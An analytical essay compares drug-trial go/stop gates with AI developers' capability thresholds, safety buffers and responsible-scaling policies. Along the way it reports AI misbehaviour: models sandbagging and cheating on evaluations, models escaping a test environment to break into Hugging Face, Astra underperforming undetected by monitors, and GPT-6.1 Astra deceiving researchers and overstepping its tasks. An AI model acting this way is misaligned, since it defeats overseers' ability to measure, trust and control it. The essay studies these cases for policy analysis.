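Developers also compare new models with old ones. The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) describes a *relative capability assessment*, in which a developer can judge a model safe because it scores consistently lower than another model the developer already considers safe. When two models take the same test, Miller recommends comparing their scores task by task, because the same tasks tend to be hard for both. If their scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, this halves the variance of the estimated difference, as doubling the number of tasks would.

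### Errors that more tasks won't cure

Suppose the testers elicited only four fifths of the ability of the model that solved 80 of 200 tasks. Its true rate would then be 50% instead of 40%, and the upper bound would be 58% instead of 46%. With 20,000 tasks and the same weak elicitation, the upper bound on the score would be 40.6%, and the developer would be almost certain that the rate was about 40% when it was really 50%.

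| Source of error | Effect on the score | Likely mistake at the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Weak elicitation | Too low | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Refusals | Too low | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Model recognizes the test and holds back | Too low | Clearing a dangerous model |
| Leaked test items | Too high | Unnecessary safeguards |
| Cheating | Too high | Unnecessary safeguards |
| Tasks too easy | Stuck near the maximum | Failing to tell strong models apart |

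A model can fail a task because it lacks the right tools or runs out of time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR tries to prevent such failures. It first runs a new model on a small set of practice tasks, chooses the software that lets the model use tools and work through many steps, and fixes failures unrelated to the model's ability. It then runs the main test on separate tasks and checks that the model had a large enough budget. These steps make a low score more credible, but they can't rule out that a more inventive tester would have got better results from the model.

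Refusals are easier to deal with because a tester can see them. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to distinguish a model that refuses to answer from one that can't.

A model that recognizes a test may sandbag, or underperform on purpose, which makes its score too low. A model can also exploit loopholes in a test, which can make its score too high, and Bengio and colleagues report that models now do this more often. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes using an AI system to review the reasoning of OpenAI's GPT-5. METR concluded that the model was probably not sandbagging, but found many cases of cheating. When METR finds cheating in its own tests, people review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores.

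If the answers to a test leak into a model's training data, the model can reproduce them without having the ability being tested. Comparing scores on public and private tasks is one way to check for this. METR's main measure is the *time horizon*, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. In March, when about 15% of its tasks were public, METR (2026) recalculated horizons without them. Leaving out the public tasks changed most models' horizons by no more than 5% to 10%, but the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from about 12 hours to 7.

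This may not be a leak, although it looks like one. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on any of the public tasks. The difference came almost entirely from a few tasks about optimizing AI software, a kind of work Opus 4.6 does well elsewhere. METR suspects that the drop mainly shows how much a few tasks can move the result.

Leaked test answers make a model look more dangerous than it is. In a relative capability assessment, which compares a new model with an older one, this can lead a developer to release a model it should have held back. If the older model had seen the answers and the new one hadn't, the new one would look weaker than a model the developer already considers safe.

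Tests also become less informative as models improve, because once every new model scores close to 100%, a developer can't tell a slightly better model from a much better one. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes this problem at METR, where Cotra works. Only 19 of the tasks in METR's suite were thought to take people more than eight hours, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. The 95% interval for its time horizon ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. No matter how carefully a developer ran this test, it could not have ruled out that the model had passed a 40-hour threshold. By November 2026 METR had added much longer tasks, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026).

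### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

An accurate score is useful only if the test measures something closely related to the danger. In medicine, a *surrogate endpoint* is a quicker or easier measurement that researchers use in place of the outcome they care about. The QT interval, for example, is a surrogate for a deadly heart rhythm.

A drug can improve a surrogate outcome and still increase deaths. People who have many irregular heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, so in the 1980s doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested this practice in patients whose irregular beats had responded to the drugs. Over about ten months, 63 of 755 patients on encainide or flecainide died, more than double the rate on placebo (26 of 743).

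A developer could make the mistake of lowering a model's test score without making the model less dangerous. Suppose a model scores above the threshold on a biology test, and the developer trains it until it scores below. The model may still help an attacker who asks in a different way. A test is a more trustworthy warning sign if nobody has trained the model to do badly on it.

Test scores can also exaggerate danger. Models that outscored most virologists on written questions gave novices only modest help, if any, in Active Site's laboratory trial. The gap between test scores and practical usefulness may be even larger in other kinds of work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons inferred from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured in their own work, at 80% reliability. The benchmark horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41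 times as long as Google's. Naam had to infer the benchmark horizons from a different index of AI ability, so the exact ratios are doubtful, but only an enormous error could explain the whole gap.

The gap exists partly because benchmarks favor tasks that a program can score. METR found that models did substantially worse when people judged the work as a whole. Newsroom America reports that METR also asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Benchmarks may therefore be better surrogates for hacking, where an attack either gets into the system or doesn't, than for planning a biological attack, where a program can't check most of the steps.

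In *Predictive validity in drug discovery*, Scannell, Bosley and colleagues measure the quality of a surrogate by its *predictive validity*, which for drugs is the correlation between the score a test gives each candidate and how useful that candidate would be in people. They argue that small changes in this correlation matter far more than most researchers realize. When good drugs are rare, raising it from 0.5 to 0.6 can improve the odds of choosing a useful drug more than testing 10 or even 100 times as many candidates. For example, they say researchers who tested a few hundred compounds in live animals around 1930 were more productive at finding antibiotics than later companies that screened about ten million compounds against isolated targets.

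The same arithmetic applies to dangerous models. Suppose that danger and test scores both follow bell curves, and that 16% of models are dangerous. The table gives the probability that a model with an exactly average score is dangerous.

| Predictive validity | Chance that an average-scoring model is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16% |
| 0.5 | 12% |
| 0.7 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 1% |

With a predictive validity of 0.5, the score hardly changes what the developer should believe. Adding questions of the same kind would reduce random error, but it wouldn't make the questions more relevant.

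Predictive validity is hard to measure in both fields because some wrong decisions are never discovered. Drug companies never learn whether the candidates they rejected would have worked. AI developers rarely learn whether a model they restricted would have caused harm without the restrictions. They could discover that a model they cleared was dangerous, but only after someone misused it.

### Allowing for growth

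A test result also goes out of date. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report METR's finding that time horizons on its largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. After *t* months, the horizon of the best models has therefore grown by a factor of

2^(*t*/3.6).

If a developer's latest test result is three months old, its newest model may have a horizon about 1.8 times as long as the one measured. The factor is about 3.2 after six months and 10 after a year.

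The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizon of any one model. METR's analysis in March found that the choice of tasks alone could move a horizon by a factor of two in either direction. Other reasonable ways of fitting the data lowered recent models' horizons by up to 35%, and correcting for noise in the human completion times might lower them by about 30% more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including failed human attempts would raise them by 28% to 47%. A systematic error in the human times could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But none of these variations changed the doubling time by more than 10%, because an error that multiplies every model's horizon by the same number doesn't change the growth rate.

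The growth rate also helps to set the *safety buffer* between an alert threshold like Google DeepMind's and the dangerous level. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a horizon of 200 hours. The developer tests its models every three months and needs another month to put safeguards in place. It also allows a factor of 2 for random error and 1.5 for weak elicitation. The buffer is then

2^(4/3.6) × 2 × 1.5 ≈ 6.5,

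and the developer should raise the alert at 200/6.5, or about 31 hours. The longest horizon that Kinniment and colleagues report for a public model is 27 hours, so that model would just clear.

Unlike the other two factors, the growth factor can change quickly. METR's estimates of the doubling time have depended on the tasks it uses. METR (2026) introduced a new set in January and revised its estimate for models released since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Growth may also be speeding up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports the conclusion of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The interval for that estimate runs from 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found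 most informative, so outsiders can't check the estimate properly. The last row of the table shows what would happen if the present rate doubled.

| Doubling time | Growth in four months | Alert level |
|---|---|---|
| 165 days | 1.7-fold | 40 hours |
| 131 days | 1.9-fold | 35 hours |
| 3.6 months | 2.2-fold | 31 hours |
| 1.8 months | 4.7-fold | 14 hours |

A developer using the oldest estimate would wait until 40 hours, although the present rate calls for an alert at 31. If progress doubled in speed, the growth factor would be squared, and the alert level would fall well below the 27-hour model.

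The calculation also assumes smooth growth, but developers release models one at a time, and some are much better than their predecessors. According to Cotra, the measured horizon rose from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months later. The horizon grew by a factor of 2.4, although even the current doubling time would predict only 1.6. Random error may account for part of the jump, but a developer can't assume it did.

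Defining a buffer as a multiple of hours is questionable, because the same multiple could represent a small improvement at one point on the scale and a large one at another. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data and found that models get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks much more easily than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases.

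The buffer for biology would be little more than a guess. The research group Epoch AI found that the recent acceleration was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and use them in training. Novices' success in a laboratory might grow much more slowly than software horizons, or it might stay flat for years and then rise suddenly when models solved whatever problem had been holding them back.

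A large buffer can also trigger the alert too early. If the test were accurate and the trend continued, a model that triggered the alert at 31 hours would be almost ten months of progress away from the dangerous level. The developer could respond to the alert with more thorough tests instead of immediate safeguards, much as a drug company looks at other evidence when a result falls in the consider zone. The developer could also test more often. Monthly tests would cut the growth factor from 2.2 to 1.5 and raise the alert level to about 45 hours, though METR says that one evaluation usually takes at least a week or two.

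## Do decision-makers keep to their gates once the results arrive?

A go/stop rule or safety buffer is no protection if the people who wrote it drop it when they dislike the result. Drug developers therefore fix their rules before anyone sees the data. Someone who has seen the results can usually find an outcome, a group of patients or a cut-off that gives the answer they hoped for, often without meaning to cheat.

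Suppose a company runs two trials of a useless drug, each with a 2.5% chance of finding a significant benefit. If both trials have to succeed, the drug passes about once in 1,600 tries. If the company can argue after seeing the results that only the better trial should count, the drug passes about once in 20.

### Aducanumab

When the FDA reviewed aducanumab, an earlier drug related to lecanemab, it had to decide whether to believe the more favorable of two trials. Biogen had run both trials, EMERGE and ENGAGE, with the same design, and together they enrolled 3,285 people with early Alzheimer's disease. The main outcome was the change on the CDR-SB dementia scale over 18 months.

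The plan included a *futility rule*, which ends a trial early if it has little chance of succeeding. Biogen would stop if both trials had less than a 20% chance of a significant result. If the remaining data continue the trend so far, that chance is

Φ((*Z*/√*t* − 1.96) / √(1 − *t*)),

where *t* is the fraction of the data already collected and *Z* is the estimate so far divided by its standard error. Halfway through a trial, the chance drops below 20% if the estimate is less than about one standard error above zero.

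Both trials fell short, and Biogen stopped them in March 2019. But patients had stayed in the trials while the analysts worked, which produced more data. In October Biogen announced that, with these data included, EMERGE had succeeded. Patients on the high dose had declined 0.39 points less than patients on placebo, with a confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.69. In ENGAGE, patients on the high dose declined 0.03 points more than those on placebo.

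The futility rule was partly to blame for the reversal. Fixing a rule in advance prevents people from bending it but doesn't ensure that the rule is good. This one assumed the drug worked equally well in both trials, so it predicted each trial's remaining data from their combined results. Suppose that, halfway through, the estimate is 1.25 standard errors above zero in one trial and exactly zero in the other. If the first trial's own trend continues, it has a 39% chance of success. If its remaining data instead follow the average of the two trends, as the rule assumes, the chance is only 18%, and the rule ends both trials.

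Biogen explained the conflict by pointing out that more patients in EMERGE had received the full course of the high dose. This explanation was plausible, but Biogen had thought of it after seeing the results. FDA staff disagreed, and the agency's statisticians were unconvinced. In November 2020 the FDA asked its outside advisers whether EMERGE could serve as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Of the eleven who voted, ten said no and one was uncertain.

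The FDA approved aducanumab anyway in June 2021, on different grounds. The agency's decades-old accelerated approval route accepts a surrogate endpoint that is reasonably likely to predict a benefit, and aducanumab clearly removed amyloid from the brain. But the FDA had told its advisers that it wasn't using amyloid as a surrogate, so they never voted on the grounds for approval. Three of them resigned after the approval. The FDA gave Biogen about nine years to complete a confirmatory trial of the drug's benefit. In January 2024, Biogen announced that it would end that trial and stop selling the drug, for reasons it said were unrelated to safety or effectiveness.

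The benefit in EMERGE may have been real, since lecanemab later slowed decline by a similar amount, 0.45 points. But the whole confidence interval for EMERGE lies below the 1 to 2 points that a reviewer might call important, and ENGAGE showed no benefit. The FDA normally requires a company to prove that a drug works before approving it, but here it approved the drug on inconclusive evidence and asked for the proof later.

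### Anthropic's precaution in May 2025

Anthropic responded to inconclusive evidence in the opposite way when it released Claude Opus 4. After its uplift trial, it could not rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for helping novices make weapons.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) already covered this situation. If the company couldn't show that a model was far enough below the threshold, it would act as though the model had crossed it. In a footnote, Anthropic predicted a long period in which it could not show that models were close to a threshold but could not rule out the risk either. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, made the decision. If they decided to release a model, they had to inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust before going ahead.

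Anthropic released the model under its *AI Safety Level 3* (ASL-3) standard, a package of protections against misuse and theft. Classifiers, which are separate AI systems, screen questions and answers for help with weapons. More than 100 security controls protect the model itself. One limits how fast data can leave the company's computers, which makes the model harder to steal because its file is enormous. Anthropic said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that the model was below the threshold.

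Anthropic did what its rule required, but the choice was relatively easy. According to its *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company had begun work on the safeguards before the model needed them, and it could still sell the model once they were in place.

Even so, on May 14, eight days before the release, when it would have to meet the ASL-3 security standard, Anthropic narrowed the range of thieves the standard covers. The standard had previously left out only highly sophisticated employees working for a foreign state, but the new version left out all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that a novice would be much more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public model than by stealing a copy, and that few employees could steal one.

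The reasoning is sound, but the timing invites suspicion, and *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026) gives that suspicion some support. Holden Karnofsky, who works on the policy at Anthropic, writes that some people had understood the standard to cover skilled employees with authorized access, a goal he thinks would have been unrealistic in the time available.

Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* found another change. In 2023 Anthropic promised that, before it reached ASL-3, it would define the next level of safeguards, ASL-4, and the tests that would warn of it. By May 2025 it had described the abilities that would require ASL-4, but not the warning tests. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its board had to approve every change. It had dropped the promise in March 2025 and recorded this in the policy's change log,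 though few readers would have noticed.

### The rewrite of February 2026

Anthropic made the larger change on February 24, 2026, when it replaced the policy with version 3.0. Under the old policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer proposed changes, and the board approved them after consulting the Trust.

One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave was a "zone of ambiguity" around its thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low. But those tests couldn't show that the risk was high, and a large laboratory trial hadn't settled the matter. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would provide evidence to persuade governments and other companies to act, but its own uncertainty weakened that case.

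The second reason was that the American government had turned toward competitiveness and growth, and federal action on safety was slow. The third was that Anthropic might be unable to meet the requirements for more capable models alone. It cited a RAND report on protecting models from the most capable state hackers, which calls the necessary level of security "currently not possible" and says reaching it would probably require help from national security agencies.

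Karnofsky had pushed for the rewrite for about a year. He says Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability of reaching the next thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to have the required protections ready by then without pausing development, perhaps for years. He thinks a company that paused alone on ambiguous evidence would seem to be raising a false alarm, while less careful rivals took advantage.

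He also says that under the old rule, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, so the people applying the rule faced "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it hadn't. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable calls, but he wanted to remove the pressure. He expects its new risk reports to be more honest because there is no automatic penalty for finding a high risk.

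Karnofsky defends the old policy's record on smaller goals. He says the policy got many departments to cooperate on making the models harder to trick, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. He concludes that a policy works best when its goals are ambitious but achievable. He also accepts that Anthropic gave people the false impression that it had bound itself to pause.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, complains that many people had relied on Anthropic's earlier promises when making important decisions. He finds no gate before release in the new policy. The requirement to make a "strong argument" that its models are safe applies only in some circumstances, and Anthropic itself judges the argument's strength. He also repeats another critic's argument that a company shows self-governance doesn't work if it can't trust itself to measure the abilities that would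 trigger a pause.

Williams and Freund, who reviewed the rewrite for GovAI, were more forgiving. They were hostile at first but became mostly favorable. They worry that Anthropic is now more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse. But they had never expected Anthropic to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would break.

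They also describe a less publicized change. The old policy had a threshold for a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, and required the company to explain how it had reduced the resulting risks to acceptable levels. Version 3.0 removed that threshold and kept only a much higher one for automated research. Of all the changes in the rewrite, this one is most like changing a trial's main outcome halfway through, because Anthropic removed the gate that its models would have reached first.

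Anthropic deserves some credit for changing the rule openly and before a model had clearly crossed one of the thresholds with burdensome consequences. The FDA would have faced much less criticism in 2021 if it had announced in 2018 that it would accept amyloid as a surrogate. But Anthropic's leaders already expected to reach those thresholds soon, so they changed the rule with some idea of the results. Karnofsky's account of the pressure could also support a different remedy. If the people who would be burdened by a finding can't judge it impartially, Anthropic could have kept the consequences of crossing a threshold and let someone else judge whether a model had crossed it.

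### Astra and the Critical threshold

Karnofsky predicted in February that no leading AI company would significantly slow its development because of such a policy. OpenAI tested the prediction in August.

On August 7, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the company's Critical level for hacking. The evidence was a few days of internal tests and expert opinion. OpenAI paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, such as isolated test environments, and began monitoring the model for risky actions wherever it could use tools. It also promised to let government agencies and some AI safety organizations test the model.

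OpenAI's framework required safeguards for a Critical model even during development, but it didn't specify how sure the company must be that a model is Critical. OpenAI chose to act on suspicion. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* suggests that no leading developer had previously committed to slowing one of its own models because of its hacking capabilities.

OpenAI had another reason to slow down. In July, some of its other models had escaped from a test environment and broken into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on August 18, attributes the slowdown to both developments. It says OpenAI paused *reinforcement learning*, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to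 release. OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold. A later post says the two-week pause followed the break-in, so the threshold alone might not have stopped the training.

The new monitoring system has its own gate. When it reports a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to show that the alarm is false, and if they can't, they are expected to pause the work. The default when in doubt is therefore to stop, as in the FDA's gates for harm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the work it covers.

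In further testing, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that Astra had seen some of the material in training, so it built a replacement from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August. All were in V8, the software that runs web page code in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did much better on these than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and also found and used two previously unknown flaws.

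Experts then tested Astra against a well-protected browser and operating system. It found new flaws in both and combined them into complete attacks. In one, opening a web page was enough to let the model run commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded on September 1 that Astra was Critical.

These last tests are much better evidence than either benchmark, because a leaked answer can't explain an attack through a flaw that nobody had discovered. But one of the framework's two definitions of Critical requires such attacks on "many" well-protected systems, and OpenAI described tests on only a few. The other requires a new kind of attack, planned and carried out from a general goal. OpenAI didn't say which definition Astra had met. It used the same wording for both definitions in August and September, so it didn't move the threshold while collecting the evidence.

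The large training run had restarted on August 28, after OpenAI introduced new safety requirements. On September 3, two days after the designation, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's leaders had to judge, without a numerical threshold, whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm.

The published evidence on safeguards was good but incomplete. When OpenAI tested known tricks for getting help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each new trick had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would have about an even chance of getting through within eight attempts. OpenAI therefore adds other layers of protection, including classifiers and stricter limits for suspicious accounts. It also initially reserved the most advanced hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Because of this restriction,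 some agencies and businesses can't use the model to find and repair their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

OpenAI also had to consider what Astra might do without a malicious user. In a test modeled on the July break-in, GPT-5.6 Sol went after forbidden targets 56% of the time, and Astra never did. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers told Astra to underperform on purpose, it could do so without the monitors detecting it. Six days after the release, OpenAI revised its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to add that the absence of observed failures doesn't establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

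OpenAI mostly kept to its gate. It treated doubt as a reason for caution, stopped work that didn't meet the new requirements and accepted a real delay. Karnofsky could reply that a two-week pause and a release less than a month after the first warning are not a significant slowdown. The delay was far shorter than the years he feared at Anthropic. OpenAI itself decided whether its safeguards were adequate, and it passed the gate quickly because it could build ones that it considered adequate.

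### A model that failed on behavior

Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was expected to be considerably better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help.

The problem was *alignment*, or whether a model behaves as its developers intend. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) relays a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and taken actions beyond its assigned tasks. *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* (Moon, 2026) cites a similar account in the *New York Times*.

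An alignment gate concerns what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Safeguards help less at such a gate than at a capability threshold, because a model that deceives its testers may also deceive its monitors. The result was simply to stop, as when a drug proves too toxic in phase 1.

OpenAI had tightened its alignment requirements in August and introduced tests that a model had to pass before employees could use it widely, so some kind of rule existed before the results on GPT-6.1 Astra came in. But the August and September posts gave no pass mark, so outsiders can't tell how badly the model failed or whether the company would have stopped a slightly better one.

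The decision still counts in OpenAI's favor, because it gave up a finished product it could legally have sold. But the company could bear the loss, since GPT-6 Astra was still available and it released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

### When rivals have no gate

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow themselves exceptions to their gates. OpenAI can relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, as long as it stays more protective than the rival and doesn't meaningfully add to the overall risk. OpenAI didn't invoke this clause in any of its posts about Astra in August and September.

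Anthropic widened its exception over time. GovAI explains that the 2023 policy allowed weaker safeguards only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer being about to cause a global catastrophe. The next version allowed them if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections, but Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall danger and press the American government to act. Version 3.0 makes the lower level of protection the default.

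The argument for such clauses is reasonable, since extra protections on OpenAI's model prevent little harm if a novice can get the same dangerous help from another company's. But a company that uses its clause may give the next company grounds to use its own. OpenAI's requirement to keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's only weakly limits how far they can fall. If OpenAI's safeguards stopped 95% of misuse and the rival's stopped 50%, OpenAI could weaken its own to 51% and still meet the requirement. To justify keeping them any stronger, it would have to rely on its own estimate of the overall risk.

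Drug companies have no equivalent clause. A competitor's unsafe drug doesn't entitle a company to skip the FDA's review, because the agency can keep both drugs off the market.

In August OpenAI slowed down although its main competitor, Anthropic, didn't. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic considered a similar pause unnecessary because its safeguards already prevented the kind of behavior that might require one. So one leading company can pause briefly without an agreement, but this case doesn't show whether it could pause for long.

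### Who else can check?

The table compares who made each decision and what part outsiders played.

| Decision | Rule written beforehand | Who decided | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve aducanumab, 2021 | Proof of benefit, or a surrogate likely to predict it | FDA | Advisers had voted against relying on EMERGE |
| Apply ASL-3, 2025 | Assume the threshold is crossed unless shown otherwise | Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Policy left outside advice before the decision optional |
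| Release GPT-6 Astra, 2026 | Safeguards must sufficiently minimize severe harm | OpenAI's leaders | Outsiders tried to break the safeguards; OpenAI told the White House of the delay |
| Shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, 2026 | Alignment standards without a published pass mark | OpenAI | None reported |

Aducanumab shows that outside checks can fail. The FDA overruled its advisers, whose votes aren't binding. But their vote was public, so anyone could see that the agency had gone against it and ask why. The European Medicines Agency made its own decision and refused to recommend the drug, and Medicare, the American health insurance program for older people, would pay for it only in clinical trials. Although Biogen had permission to sell aducanumab, it had hardly any buyers.

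No outside body had to approve any of the AI decisions. Anthropic's 2025 policy said the company would probably seek outside opinions before high-stakes decisions. It also arranged a yearly third-party review of whether Anthropic had followed its procedures, which explicitly did not cover whether its conclusions were right. Version 3.0 of the policy requires outside review of a risk report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a significant part of the text. Williams and Freund say that, for now, the company is assessing its own work. Anthropic answers that no well-established organizations exist to do the reviews. Williams and Freund reply that Anthropic could help create such organizations by promising to use them.

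OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm the company's claims or add to the evidence. These assessments can reveal a mistake, but OpenAI still decides how to respond. When OpenAI slowed Astra, the American government had no finished process for reviewing new models. A White House official said the company had voluntarily told the administration of its plans. The Next Web's *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over ‘critical’ cyber risk* calls the referee "absent" and doubts that the pause would survive commercial pressure.

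Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed much stronger controls in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). Leading developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators working inside their companies. The government could block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before letting a much stronger model help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the industry would shape the rules for its own benefit (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026).

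Sacks is right that large companies can afford such requirements more easily than small ones. But the plan would also apply to Amodei's own company, and it addresses the weakness that Karnofsky described. An evaluator who loses no money when a model crosses a threshold has less reason to deny that it did. METR had an early version of this access when it assessed Anthropic in October. Embedded evaluators could see evidence that a company keeps from the public, but they would need the right to publish their conclusions or report them to someone with the power to act.

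Speed is a harder problem. The FDA took about 11 months to review aducanumab after Biogen applied. At METR's current estimate of growth, AI time horizons would double three times in that period, so the model under review would be far behind the newest ones by the time the FDA's equivalent reached a decision. Amodei's 60 to 90 days fits the pace of AI better, but it leaves little time for evidence that is slow to gather, such as Active Site's laboratory trial.

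## Should the drug developer's rule govern capability gates?

Outside reviewers need a rule to apply, however quickly they work. A drug developer's rule sets a minimal relevant effect and how confident the developer must be that the true effect exceeds it. AI developers have good reasons to adopt a minimum, but the confidence levels that suit a drug company would be reckless in a gate for dangerous capabilities.

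### Why ignore a real effect?

Writers on AI policy have already assumed some minimum increase in risk. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) proposed calling a capability dangerous only if access to it "significantly increases the risk of harm" compared with what people could do without the model. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), from the University of California, Berkeley, advises developers to look for "substantial" increases in risk, which it defines as "something greater than detectable". The same distinction separates a useful painkiller from Company A's, although the paper doesn't say how much greater than detectable an increase must be.

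Neither document explains what would go wrong without a minimum, but if any measurable gain over an older model triggered safeguards, the trigger would depend on the size of the test. A developer that compared two models on 200 tasks each could detect a difference of about 10 percentage points, and with 20,000 tasks it could detect 1 point. A careful developer would have to add safeguards to models that a careless one could release without them, so companies would have a reason to test less thoroughly.

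Safeguards also hinder legitimate work. For example, OpenAI's limits on GPT-6 Astra's hacking abilities kept some agencies and businesses from using it to repair their own systems.

Too many safeguards can also make each one less effective. Suppose a company's monitors screen a million conversations a day, ten of which are dangerous. The monitors catch nine of these but also flag 0.1% of the harmless conversations, or about 1,000, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. If the company starts monitoring ten more subjects in which the model gives only slight help, it could add 10,000 false alarms a day and hardly any real ones. Reviewers would have less time for each alarm and more reason to dismiss it.

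Anthropic once set a threshold too low. Its first policy required stronger safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and adapt without human help. In October 2024 Anthropic decided that the level of ability it had chosen didn't justify those safeguards. It turned the threshold into a "checkpoint", which prompts more tests and faster preparation of safeguards. The correction was sensible, but raising a published threshold makes a company look as if it is weakening its promises.

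### Unequal losses

The main argument against copying the drug developer's rule is that the two possible mistakes have very different costs. Let *p* be the probability that a model's uplift exceeds the dangerous level. Safeguards cost *C* whether or not the model turns out to need them. A dangerous model without safeguards causes harm *H*, and safeguards avert a fraction *e* of that harm. The expected losses are

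without safeguards: *pH*

with safeguards: *C* + *p*(1 − *e*)*H*.

The developer should therefore add safeguards when

*p* > *C* / (*eH*).

Suppose safeguards cost 1 unit, a dangerous model would cause 50 units of harm, and safeguards would avert 80% of it. The trigger is 1/(0.8 × 50), or 2.5%. These values are invented, but the formula is standard. *A Hybrid Statistical Learning Framework for Capability-Based Decision Support in Manufacturing* (2026) gives a version for approving factory processes: approve only if the probability of failure is no more than

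cost of a false rejection / (cost of a false rejection + cost of a false acceptance).

In the AI example, needless safeguards waste 1 unit. Wrongly leaving them out loses 39 units, which is the 40 units of harm they would have prevented minus the 1 unit saved. The limit is again 1/(1 + 39), or 2.5%.

Abellan and colleagues required 70% confidence for a go decision in the Alzheimer's example. If an AI developer waited until it was 70% sure that a model was dangerous, it would accept up to 28 units of avoidable expected harm to save 1 unit of cost. The same formula can justify the drug company's 70%, however. If a phase 3 trial costs 70% of what a good drug would be worth, the company breaks even at a 70% chance that the drug is good.

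Drug regulators' gates for harm are a much closer match. If the developer has little prior information about a model, a 2.5% trigger is the same as clearing the model only when the whole 95% interval lies below the threshold, as the FDA required of diabetes drugs. The pooled result of Active Site's laboratory trial left a 13% probability that the uplift was more than twofold. That is about five times the trigger, so the developer should add safeguards.

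The trigger depends heavily on the assumed harm and on how well the safeguards work.

| Harm from a dangerous model, if safeguards cost 1 | Trigger if safeguards avert 80% | Trigger if safeguards avert 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.5% | 50% |
| 50 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 0.13% | 0.5% |

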